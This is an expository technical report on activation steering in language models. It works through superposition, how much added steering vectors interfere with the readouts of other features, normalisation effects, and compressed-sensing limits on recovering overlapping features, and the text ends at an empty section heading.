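# Interference limits on activation steering when features share nearly orthogonal directions

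## Features, superposition and steering vectors

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave a model the opening words "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when unsteered, but with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when they added a vector for love.

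Activation steering takes little compute, but it can have side effects. Language models appear to represent many more properties of text than they have internal numbers to store them in. If so, the directions that represent those properties must overlap, and a vector aimed at one property also slightly affects others. Estimating the size of these effects requires some background on what the internal numbers are and how a model stores properties in them.

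### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of d numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, and the model uses the final result to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. GPT-2-XL, an early model that Turner and colleagues steered, has d = 1,600, and Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, has d = 5,376.

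In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the activation rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, and whatever it adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The same is true of a vector that a researcher adds by hand, so an addition at one layer can affect everything downstream.

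Neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. The feed-forward part of a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is a proposal about how information sits in an activation. A feature is a property of the text or of the coming answer that the model represents, such as "is in French". According to the hypothesis, the activation x is a weighted sum:

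$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, a_i$$

Here z_i is the value of feature i on this text (zero if the feature is absent), a_i is its feature direction, and m is the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal heavily at Wimbledon. Its activation would be the sum of directions for tennis, each player, England, a decisive victory and so on, each scaled by how strongly the property holds. The features may be complicated functions of the text, and only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear.

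The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists directions researchers have since found for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. It also shows how much the accuracy of a linear readout can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy at one layer rose to 99% when the readouts classified stones as "mine" or "yours" instead.

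Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Several models represent the days of the week on a circle, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a character count represented along a curve. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers but finds plenty of evidence that a single direction approximates some features well over a useful range. The interference calculations apply to these features, and steering with a fixed vector assumes that the target is one of them.

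### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. If m were no larger than d, a model with m features could give each its own perpendicular direction, and no feature would interfere with another. Superposition is the representation of more features than dimensions, using directions that overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that vocabulary alone puts language models over the limit, since they represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, they found the geometry that strong superposition predicts.

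A d-dimensional space can hold more than d feature directions because the limit of d applies only to directions at exact right angles. If each pair can miss a right angle by a small fixed amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Sparsity also helps. A headline about tennis activates a handful of features and leaves nearly all the others, such as those for algebraic geometry and Python code, at zero. If k of m features are active, a readout picks up only k small disturbances, however large m is.

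Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can learn this arrangement by themselves. They trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five using a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

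Neighbouring feature directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is about 0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along a neighbouring direction gives a reading of 0.31 even if the neighbouring feature is inactive, and this false reading is called interference. The reading along each of the two more distant directions is −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller. Mathematicians call the largest overlap between any two unit feature directions the coherence.

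In most of these toy models, features occurred independently of each other, but features of real text are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. With realistic correlations, some of the interference was useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so if their directions lean towards each other, the presence of one word helps to reconstruct the other. Networks under tight compression, or trained with a penalty on large weights, grouped related words into clusters and arranged the months in a circle, as real language models do. The 2022 picture, in which directions are as far apart as possible, is therefore incomplete. This is a reason to expect steering to interfere most with the features most closely related to the target.

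### Writing a feature and reading it

The weighted sum describes how a model writes features into an activation. Getting a value back out is a separate matter. The simplest way is to take the inner product of the activation with a readout direction b_i. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, count a feature as linearly readable if this number stays within a tolerance ε of the true value z_i. Substituting the sum gives

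$$\langle b_i, x\rangle = z_i\,\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle$$

The first term is the signal, and a good readout direction makes its coefficient close to 1. The remaining terms are interference from the other active features. The overlap between one feature's readout direction and another feature's direction has to be small, but the two feature directions themselves may overlap a good deal.

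Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. For example, suppose the cat direction is (1, 0) and the happy direction is (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. Measuring the cat feature along its own direction then gives 0.6 for a happy text with no cat in it. The readout direction (1, −0.75) avoids this error because its inner product is exactly 1 with the cat direction and 0 with the happy direction. Such perfect readouts exist for two features in two dimensions, but they cannot exist for all features at once when the number of features m exceeds the dimension d. The m × m matrix of inner products between readouts and features would have to be the identity, which has rank m, but its rank is at most d.

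A feature that is written linearly can't always be read accurately by a linear readout. The 2022 toy-model paper treated linear writing and linear reading as practically one property, on the ground that a neuron in the next layer can pick out any feature that has a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two independent features are stored in a single number, one with a plus sign and one with a minus. If both are rare, a ReLU recovers each almost perfectly, since they seldom occur together. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Recovery theorems from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, quantify this gap more generally.

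Researchers don't know a real model's features or their directions in advance. The usual tool for estimating them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a long list of quantities, almost all of which are zero on any given input. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call these quantities latents in *Gemma Scope 2*, to distinguish them from the model's actual features. For each latent, the decoder has a vector that estimates a feature direction, and the encoder has a vector that serves as a readout direction, followed by a threshold. In their autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, each encoder starts as a copy of its decoder, but the two can diverge during training.

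The single-layer autoencoders in that release have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. The largest ones for Gemma 3 27B have nearly two hundred latents per dimension. The trainers chose these settings, so they are a rough guide to plausible values of m and k, not measurements of them. Shi and colleagues document autoencoders that split one feature over several latents or merge several into one. Many features still seem to be stable across autoencoder sizes. In tests on two text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in autoencoders with some 4,000 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,000.

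### Making and adding a steering vector

Most steering vectors do not come from autoencoders. They come from a subtraction. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. A single pair is a noisy basis, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs. Each of their pairs consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. Three years later *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts this difference of means as the simple, well-supported choice. In symbols:

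$$v = \operatorname{mean}(x \text{ on prompts with the behaviour}) - \operatorname{mean}(x \text{ on prompts without it})$$

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, v is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the weight on a_i is the difference in the average value of feature i between the two sets of prompts. v points only along the target's direction if the sets differ in nothing else. Matched pairs are meant to ensure this but do not quite do so, because the answer letter is also a feature. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether the prompt ended in "A" or "B". That difference cancels only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often. A steering vector can therefore affect unintended features both by containing their directions and by overlapping with their readouts.

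Applying the vector takes one line. At a chosen layer ℓ, and for each token position t in a chosen set,

$$x_{\ell,t} \leftarrow x_{\ell,t} + c\,v$$

where c is the steering strength. Researchers settle the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues swept through all of them and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. Practice on positions varies. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues aligned it with one place in the prompt, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) mainly injects it just before the answer.

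When a user proposed eating only dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector added at a multiplier of c = 2. At c = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. On multiple-choice questions about whether the larger model would consent to being changed, the average probability of the consenting answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at c = 1 and fell to 0.45 at c = −1. But in the same test, the sycophancy vector at c = 1 slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Larger multipliers degraded the text, so the researchers capped the range.

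The value of c alone is of little use for comparing experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mostly steers Gemma 3 27B at c = 4 with vectors of average length 4,664, so the added vector is about 18,700 units long. Whether that is large depends on the activations at that layer, and McDougall and colleagues note that raw activation sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. A more useful scale sets c = 1 where the added vector is as large as the contribution of a normally active feature.

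Size also matters because a normalisation step rescales the stream before a layer reads it. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. *Chaos in reason* (2026) calculates that the division removes the part of a small added vector that points along the existing activation, and shrinks the rest in proportion to the activation's size. The stream tends to grow with depth because each layer adds its outputs to it, so the same vector usually has less effect in later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors at one layer of a Qwen mathematics model had surprisingly little effect, and inserting them just after the next layer's normalisation largely restored it.

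A large steering vector can also weaken the features already present. If it is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, their sum is 1.41 times as long as the original activation. After normalization, every feature already present reaches the next layer at about 71% of its former strength, even if its readout does not overlap with the steering vector.

Within the stream, before any normalisation, adding cv changes the readout of feature i by c⟨b_i, v⟩. This change is intended for the target feature and is interference for every other feature. How large is the interference for a typical untargeted feature? If an operator adds vectors for s behaviours at once, how large can s become before the accumulated errors exceed ε and the readouts stop being reliable?

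## How far one added vector moves the readouts of other features

The disturbance of feature i is the change that a steering vector causes in its readout:

$$\Delta_i = c\,\langle b_i, v\rangle$$

When a steering vector is added, the change in a feature's readout depends only on the steering strength c and the overlap between the feature's readout direction and the steering vector. The change is therefore the same on every text, whatever the feature's own value. In the simplest case, feature directions have length 1, each readout direction equals its feature direction, and the steering vector equals the target feature's direction. The target's readout then rises by c, and every other readout changes by c times the cosine of the angle between that feature's direction and the target's. The figures below assume this case unless otherwise noted.

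### Three directions in a plane

Three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have pairwise inner products of −1/2. Adding one unit of the first feature raises its own readout by 1 and lowers each of the other two by 1/2. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to store the colours red, green and blue in two numbers. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting a unit of red gives later layers the same activations as adding a unit of green and a unit of blue.

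A ReLU hides some of this interference. Shi and colleagues point out that it removes both false readings when only one of the three features is active, so adding red to a blank activation causes no visible disturbance. But if green is already active at strength 1, adding one unit of red halves green's reading, and adding two units reduces it to zero.

### Typical and largest overlaps in high dimensions

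A real model's feature directions are unknown, so a natural first estimate treats them as random. The squared overlap between a fixed unit vector and a random one in d dimensions averages 1/d, so the typical overlap is 1/√d. According to a lemma in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons* (2024), at least 80% of random directions overlap with the fixed vector by more than a fifth of this amount, so adding the vector would move most features' readouts at least slightly.

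The worst-hit feature matters too. Garg and colleagues bound the probability that two random directions overlap by more than μ at 2exp(−dμ²/2). Among m features, the expected number beyond μ is then at most 2m·exp(−dμ²/2). This falls to one at

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m)}{d}}$$

which is a good estimate of the largest overlap between one steering vector and m random directions.

For d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000, the typical overlap is 0.016 and the largest is about 0.08. The table gives original calculations from these formulas, in units of a normal activation. The values in its last column also depend on the assumption that the overlaps are normally distributed.

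| Steering strength c | Typical disturbance | Largest disturbance | Features moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.08 | none |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | none |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.84 | about 1,400 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 2.5 | about 290,000 |

At strength 10, the most affected feature moves by about 0.8 of a normal activation, enough to make an absent feature read as almost fully present or a present one as almost absent, depending on the direction. About half of the 1,400 features in the table move up, so with a readout threshold of 0.5, about 700 absent features would register as present, even before counting interference from the features already active on the text.

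Increasing the number of stored features from a million to a billion raises the largest overlap only from 0.084 to 0.102, because the number of features enters the formula through a logarithm. The width d has more effect, since doubling it cuts every overlap by about 30%.

Active features also interfere with each other without steering. If k features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, they disturb a typical readout by about √(k/d), while a steering vector at strength c disturbs it by c/√d. By this report's own estimate, the vector causes as much typical interference as c² extra active features, so a vector at strength 10 is equivalent to 100 of them. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders were trained with a target of 10 to 150 active latents, so a vector at strength 10 would roughly double the mean squared interference on a text near the middle of that range.

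Coherence is the largest overlap between any two features. It is higher than the largest overlap with one steering vector because a million features form half a trillion pairs. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) proves that the coherence of random directions approaches 2√(ln m/d), which is 0.116 in the example. An operator would encounter an overlap that large only by steering one of the two features in the pair that overlaps most.

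A careful arrangement of directions could lower the coherence, but only down to a limit called the Welch bound:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\langle a_i, a_j\rangle| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

In the example the bound is 0.0156, almost equal to the typical overlap of random directions. At strength 10, an arrangement that met the bound would move every other feature's readout by 0.16, compared with 0.84 for the most affected feature under random directions. Such arrangements do not always exist. *Two are better than one* (2011) notes that they cannot contain more vectors than the square of the dimension. That limit is 16.8 million here, so it does not rule out a million features, but mathematicians have not settled which sizes are possible.

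### A fixed total of squared overlaps

Could an operator pick a steering vector that happens to disturb little? If the feature directions spread evenly enough, no such vector exists. A set of directions is a tight frame if the matrices a_i a_iᵀ add up to a multiple of the identity. For m unit directions that multiple has to be m/d, because each matrix has trace 1 and the identity has trace d. For any unit vector v,

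$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle a_i, v\rangle^2 = v^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)v = \frac{m}{d}$$

The identity is standard in frame theory, but its application to steering is an original derivation. In the example, the squared overlaps sum to 244 whatever the direction of the added vector v, so changing the direction only redistributes the disturbance. If v is the target feature's own direction, 1 of the 244 is the intended effect and the other 243 falls on other features. No squared overlap exceeds 1, so at least 244 features must share the total.

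Redistributing the disturbance can still be useful when an operator wants to protect particular features, say 400 of them, by removing their directions from the steering vector. If those directions are unrelated to the target, the vector keeps about 90% of its effect on the target, and an 11% higher multiplier restores the rest. The 400 protected features then do not move, while the total squared disturbance rises from 244 to about 271. The operator can remove at most 4,095 independent directions, or 0.4% of the million features, and still have a steering vector left.

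Using readout directions b_i that differ from the feature directions a_i does not lower the total on average either. The m × m matrix of inner products ⟨b_i, a_j⟩ has rank at most d, so if every readout returns its own feature at full strength, the squared entries sum to at least m²/d. This is again an average of at least m/d per steering vector.

Real feature directions need not form a tight frame. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies uneven arrangements using the same matrix sum, called the frame operator. In its example, rock, paper and scissors point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. Adding a unit of rock doesn't change the heads and tails readouts. The squared changes in the rock, paper and scissors readouts are 1, 1/4 and 1/4, a total of 1.5. Adding a unit of heads gives a total of 2.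 The average total over the five features is 1.7, slightly more than the 1.67 of a tight frame.

The higher average follows from a theorem quoted in *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018), which implies that the average is never below m/d and equals m/d only for tight frames. When directions are spread unevenly, some features become less disruptive to steer, but others become more disruptive by at least enough to offset this. Random directions are spread almost evenly. With a million of them in 4,096 dimensions, m/d is about 244, and the total stays within about 13% of that in every direction.

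### The same bias at every token

Standard steering adds one fixed vector at every generated token, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) stress in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, so it shifts a given feature's readout by the same amount and in the same direction throughout the answer. Interference from active features changes as those features switch on and off. If this interference were independent from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens would shrink a typical error of 0.16 to 0.016, while a steering error of 0.16 would stay the same.

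Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, can pool many positions, which averages out noise that varies independently between them but preserves a constant bias. The difference is smaller in practice because a feature such as "is in French" stays active for a whole passage, and its interference persists with it.

A constant bias has the advantage of being predictable, because an operator can calculate c⟨b_i, v⟩ for any feature with a known readout direction before running the model. Some methods, such as the one in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), instead set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. The size of the disturbance then varies between tokens, but the sign of each feature's shift stays the same.

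### Steering vectors that contain other features

The calculations so far assume that the steering vector points exactly along the target, which a difference of means rarely does. If v includes feature j with weight w, its disturbance becomes

$$\Delta_j = c\,\big(w + \langle b_j, a_{\text{target}}\rangle\big)$$

A weight of only 0.084 matches the largest chance overlap in the worked example. This contamination would occur even if all feature directions were perpendicular, so it is a separate problem from superposition.

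A steering vector can also change a feature that was correlated with the intended one in the data used to build it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an "age" vector for image generation, built from prompts in which the young people were mostly women and the old people mostly men. The vector changed gender along with age. Language models have a similar problem when researchers build a vector by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on right ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) argues that if the errors fall mainly in one answer class, the vector will point partly towards a class label, and steering may just favour one answer.

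Xenos and colleagues deliberately contaminated steering vectors with a topic direction to measure the effect on steering. They built vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, once from prompts with a natural mix of topics and once from prompts drawn about 90% from a single topic cluster. With the skewed prompts, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, ten times the largest chance overlap in the worked example. The benchmark score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and instruction-following, fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the contamination caused the loss.

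That repair requires knowing the topic. Xenos and colleagues also tested a method that keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. Without topic labels, it scored 0.543 on the skewed prompts. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) instead uses autoencoder latents to identify spurious features and subtract them.

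Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether superposition itself makes it harder to find the right vector. They used synthetic activations with known feature directions, varying the number of dimensions from 512 to 5,120, with up to 100 features per dimension, 20 to 120 active background features, and five levels of coherence between 0.04 and 0.24. In each of 6,000 runs, they drew 400 contrastive pairs, took the difference of means, and measured its cosine with the true target direction.

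This cosine had a rank correlation of 0.91 with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two classes. The ratio's correlation was −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with coherence. Across six real models and 38 datasets, the same ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, the rate at which the preference for the target answer grows with steering strength.

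A short original calculation shows why coherence hardly matters here. The background features have the same distribution in both classes, so they enter the difference of means only through chance imbalances. The total squared length of these stray components is proportional to the number of active features divided by the number of pairs, and it barely depends on coherence. The experiment therefore covers chance contamination but not systematic contamination, such as a skewed topic, which more pairs would not remove. It also measures how well the vector points at its target, not how far adding it moves other readouts, and coherence can still limit that movement.

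### Added length

Even a pure steering vector weakens other features through normalisation, by an amount that depends on its length. If it is ρ times as long as the activation and perpendicular to it, every existing feature shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

The loss is 29% at ρ = 1, 11% at ρ = 0.5 and 0.5% at ρ = 0.1. Small additions therefore cause very little of this loss, whereas interference from overlap grows in direct proportion to strength, even when the addition is small.

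In the worked example, the two effects are of similar size. An activation made of 100 nearly perpendicular features at strength 1 has length 10, so steering at strength 10 gives ρ = 1. Each active feature then loses 0.29 of its reading, more than the typical interference of 0.16. The loss always weakens the readings, and it affects only the features that describe the current text. If the activation contains other large components, it is longer before steering, so the loss is smaller.

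*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives the same effect in video models, where amplifying a single very large coordinate suppresses what the layers add to the stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) works out the extreme case for language models, in which normalisation keeps the combined output of all later layers bounded however large c becomes, while the steering term cv keeps growing. At high enough strength, the steering vector dominates the final activation and the text has little influence on it.

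One remedy is to rotate the activation towards the steering direction without changing its length. Aparin and Gaintseva compared such methods in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Linear readouts of sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness worked about as well on normalised activations as on raw ones, so length carried almost no information about these concepts. But length did affect text quality. When steering was strong, letting the activation grow by a modest amount reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of up to 1.8.

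They propose that a fixed length leaves too little room for other features. A cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction leaves 71% of the original length for everything else, and making the activation 20% longer raises this to 86%. However, the next layer's normalisation cancels any uniform change in length, so extra room can't fully explain the result. A longer activation also makes the outputs of later layers relatively smaller, which may matter more.

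### Directions that cluster

Random directions are a model of what Ivanov and colleagues call incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions to save space. They contrast it with structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week. Structural overlaps can be far larger than those between random directions.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured 28 scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard in the token vectors of Gemma 3 12B. For each scale they averaged the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. Many pairs of scales had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in that model would typically overlap by 0.016. Adding a vector at strength 10 shifts the readout of a feature with cosine 0.3 by three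 normal activations, compared with 0.84 for the most disturbed of a million random features. These scales come from the model's input vectors, so the figures may differ in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer. How well such overlaps predict changes in behaviour has to be tested by experiment.

The overlaps reflected meaning, with a correlation of 0.76 to the associations between the same scales in a survey of human word ratings. This fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that networks can arrange correlated features so that interference reinforces the signal. Some of the disturbance may therefore be appropriate, since a word that becomes kinder probably should become somewhat softer too. When Kozlowski and colleagues removed the overlaps with a transformation that evens out the spread of the token vectors, the match between the model's scales and human ratings fell by about 20%.

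## What compressed sensing guarantees about recovering features

An activation may determine the value of every feature in it even when many features overlap. The activation is x = Az, where the columns of A are the m feature directions and z lists the m feature values. Because m exceeds d, the dimension of x, infinitely many vectors z give the same x. But there may be only one with at most k nonzero entries. Compressed sensing gives conditions under which that vector is unique and methods for finding it.

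Compressed sensing theorems differ in the kind of readout they allow and in whether they cover every possible set of active features or only nearly all of them. Depending on these choices, the number of simultaneously active features that can be read in a model with 4,096 dimensions and a million features ranges from about three to several hundred.

### When an activation determines its features

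Recovery can fail for the three colour directions at 120 degrees. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a third of a unit of red gives the same activation as a full unit of red plus two-thirds of a unit each of green and blue. If at most two colours can be present and no amount can be negative, the activation must come from a third of a unit of red.

Two different vectors with k nonzero entries each differ in at most 2k entries. If A maps their difference to zero, both vectors give the same activation, and, as *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) notes, no method can tell them apart. Exact recovery therefore requires every set of 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, which is possible only if 2k ≤ d. With d = 4,096, no decoder can exactly recover every combination of more than 2,048 features if their values can be any real numbers.

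Uniqueness alone is fragile, because two candidates with almost the same activation become indistinguishable under a little noise. The restricted isometry property rules out such near-ties. It requires that for every z with at most 2k nonzero entries,

$$(1-\eta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Az\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\eta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for some constant η below 1. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao defined these constants in *Decoding by Linear Programming* in 2005, as a measure of how close the columns of A come to being orthonormal when only a few of them are combined. Applied to the difference of two k-sparse vectors, the property says that the distance between their activations is close to the distance between the vectors themselves.

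### Recovery by ℓ1 minimisation

Trying every possible active set is hopeless, since a million features contain more than 10⁵³ sets of ten. ℓ1 minimisation replaces the search with a problem that computers can solve efficiently. Among all vectors that reproduce the activation, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

$$\min_{z'} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z'_i| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az' = x$$

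Suppose the activation contains one unit of red. Every vector (1 + t, t, t) gives the same activation, and ℓ1 minimisation recovers the correct one because the sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which assigns nonzero values to green and blue although both are absent. But ℓ1 minimisation fails when the activation contains one unit each of green and blue, because minus one unit of red gives the same activation and its absolute values sum to 1 instead of 2.

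*On the Theorem of Uniform Recovery of Random Sampling Matrices* (2012) explains that the exact condition for success is the null space property. It requires that, for every nonzero h with Ah = 0, any k entries of h have a smaller total absolute value than the remaining entries. For the colours, every such h is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Any one entry has a smaller absolute value than the other two combined, but any two have a larger total than the third, so recovery works for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

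This property is hard to check in a large matrix, so mathematicians usually rely on restricted isometry, which implies it when η is small enough. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that η < 1/3 suffices, but the exact boundary is higher. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) mentions an earlier proof for η < 0.472, and examples by Davies and Gribonval in which recovery fails once η reaches 0.707.

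Random matrices have the property with high probability once d is at least some constant times k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues use this classical result as the benchmark for decoders of any kind. If the constant were 1, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 545 active features out of a million. The true constant depends on the type of guarantee, so this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

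ℓ1 recovery also tolerates imperfect data. In the bound that Charles, Yap and Rozell (2013), in *Short Term Memory Capacity in Networks via the Restricted Isometry Property*, use, the error is at most a constant times the size of the noise, plus a term for whatever part of the signal lies outside its k largest entries. They applied the theory to recurrent networks that have to remember a long, sparse input sequence. The columns of A in such a network are successive powers of one matrix applied to one vector, so they are far from independent. Their proof then needs a network size proportional to log⁴ m instead of log m. A trained language model doesn't draw its feature directions independently either, and it may pay a similar price.

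These guarantees assume that the decoder knows A, the matrix of feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where researchers have to estimate the directions from the activations. It adds that a standard sparse autoencoder can't match the best sparse decoders even in theory, because its encoder applies only one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity.

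Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested encoders that make several passes. One of them, matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the feature that best fits the activation and subtracts its contribution. Replacing activations from Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with a standard autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, compared with only 0.041 for matching pursuit. A second multi-pass method, which revises all its estimates at once, helped very little after four passes and did worse than the standard encoder after sixteen. So a better decoder can recover information that a single pass misses, but extra computation doesn't guarantee it. Transformers could in principle run such a procedure across their layers, but it is unknown whether language models do.

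### The cost of reading with one inner product

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to keep every linear readout within ε of the true value for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. This is a worst-case guarantee, so one fixed set of directions has to work for all such combinations.

Their upper bound shows that order k² log m dimensions suffice. They use each feature direction as its own readout. If all overlaps are below ε/k, then k active features can shift any reading by less than k · ε/k = ε. It remains to find m directions with overlaps that small, and random ones will do. The earlier tail bound for one random overlap, 2exp(−dμ²/2), applies to each of the fewer than m²/2 pairs. With μ = ε/k, the chance that any pair breaks the limit is at most δ once

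$$d \;\ge\; \frac{2k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(2\ln m + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

For d = 4,096, a million features, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1%, this guarantees k = 3 and narrowly misses k = 4. The bound is slightly loose because the proof treats every overlap as if it were the largest. An original calculation that applies the tail bound directly to sums of overlaps, across all possible active sets, raises the guarantee to k = 5.

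Overlap between the feature directions doesn't rule out a much better choice of readouts, as the cat and happy features showed. Garg and colleagues construct a more extreme case. They start with nearly perpendicular directions c_i and add the same long vector to all of them to make the feature directions. To make the readouts, they add a different long vector to the same c_i. When the added vectors are three times as long as the c_i, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two readouts. Each feature is still readable because the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other.

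The lower bound therefore returns to the m × m matrix of inner products between readouts and features, which has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If all off-diagonal entries of an n × n matrix are below τ, the rank is at least of order

$$\frac{\ln n}{\tau^2 \ln(1/\tau)}$$

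If d is too small, Alon's theorem applied to the whole matrix guarantees only one interfering pair, meaning a readout and a feature with an inner product above ε/k, and one pair is usually harmless. Garg and colleagues instead apply the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and find that each group contains an interfering pair. With a million features and k = 10, any group of about 24,400 features has one.

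The interfering pairs form a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between the two features in each pair. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem implies that such a graph has enough lines that some readout interferes with at least 2k features. At least k of those 2k inner products have the same sign. If exactly k of the features with that sign are active, their errors add up to more than k · ε/k = ε, and the readout fails.

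To avoid this contradiction, d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). This matches the upper bound up to a factor of log k, so d must grow roughly quadratically with k even if the directions are not random. The constant in the lower bound is not known explicitly, so we can't use the bound to calculate a minimum d for a particular model.

Adding a bias and an activation function such as a ReLU does not change the growth rate. An increasing function preserves the order of its inputs, so if its output separates texts that have a feature from texts that lack it, a threshold on the linear reading also separates them. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent.

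### One given set of active features

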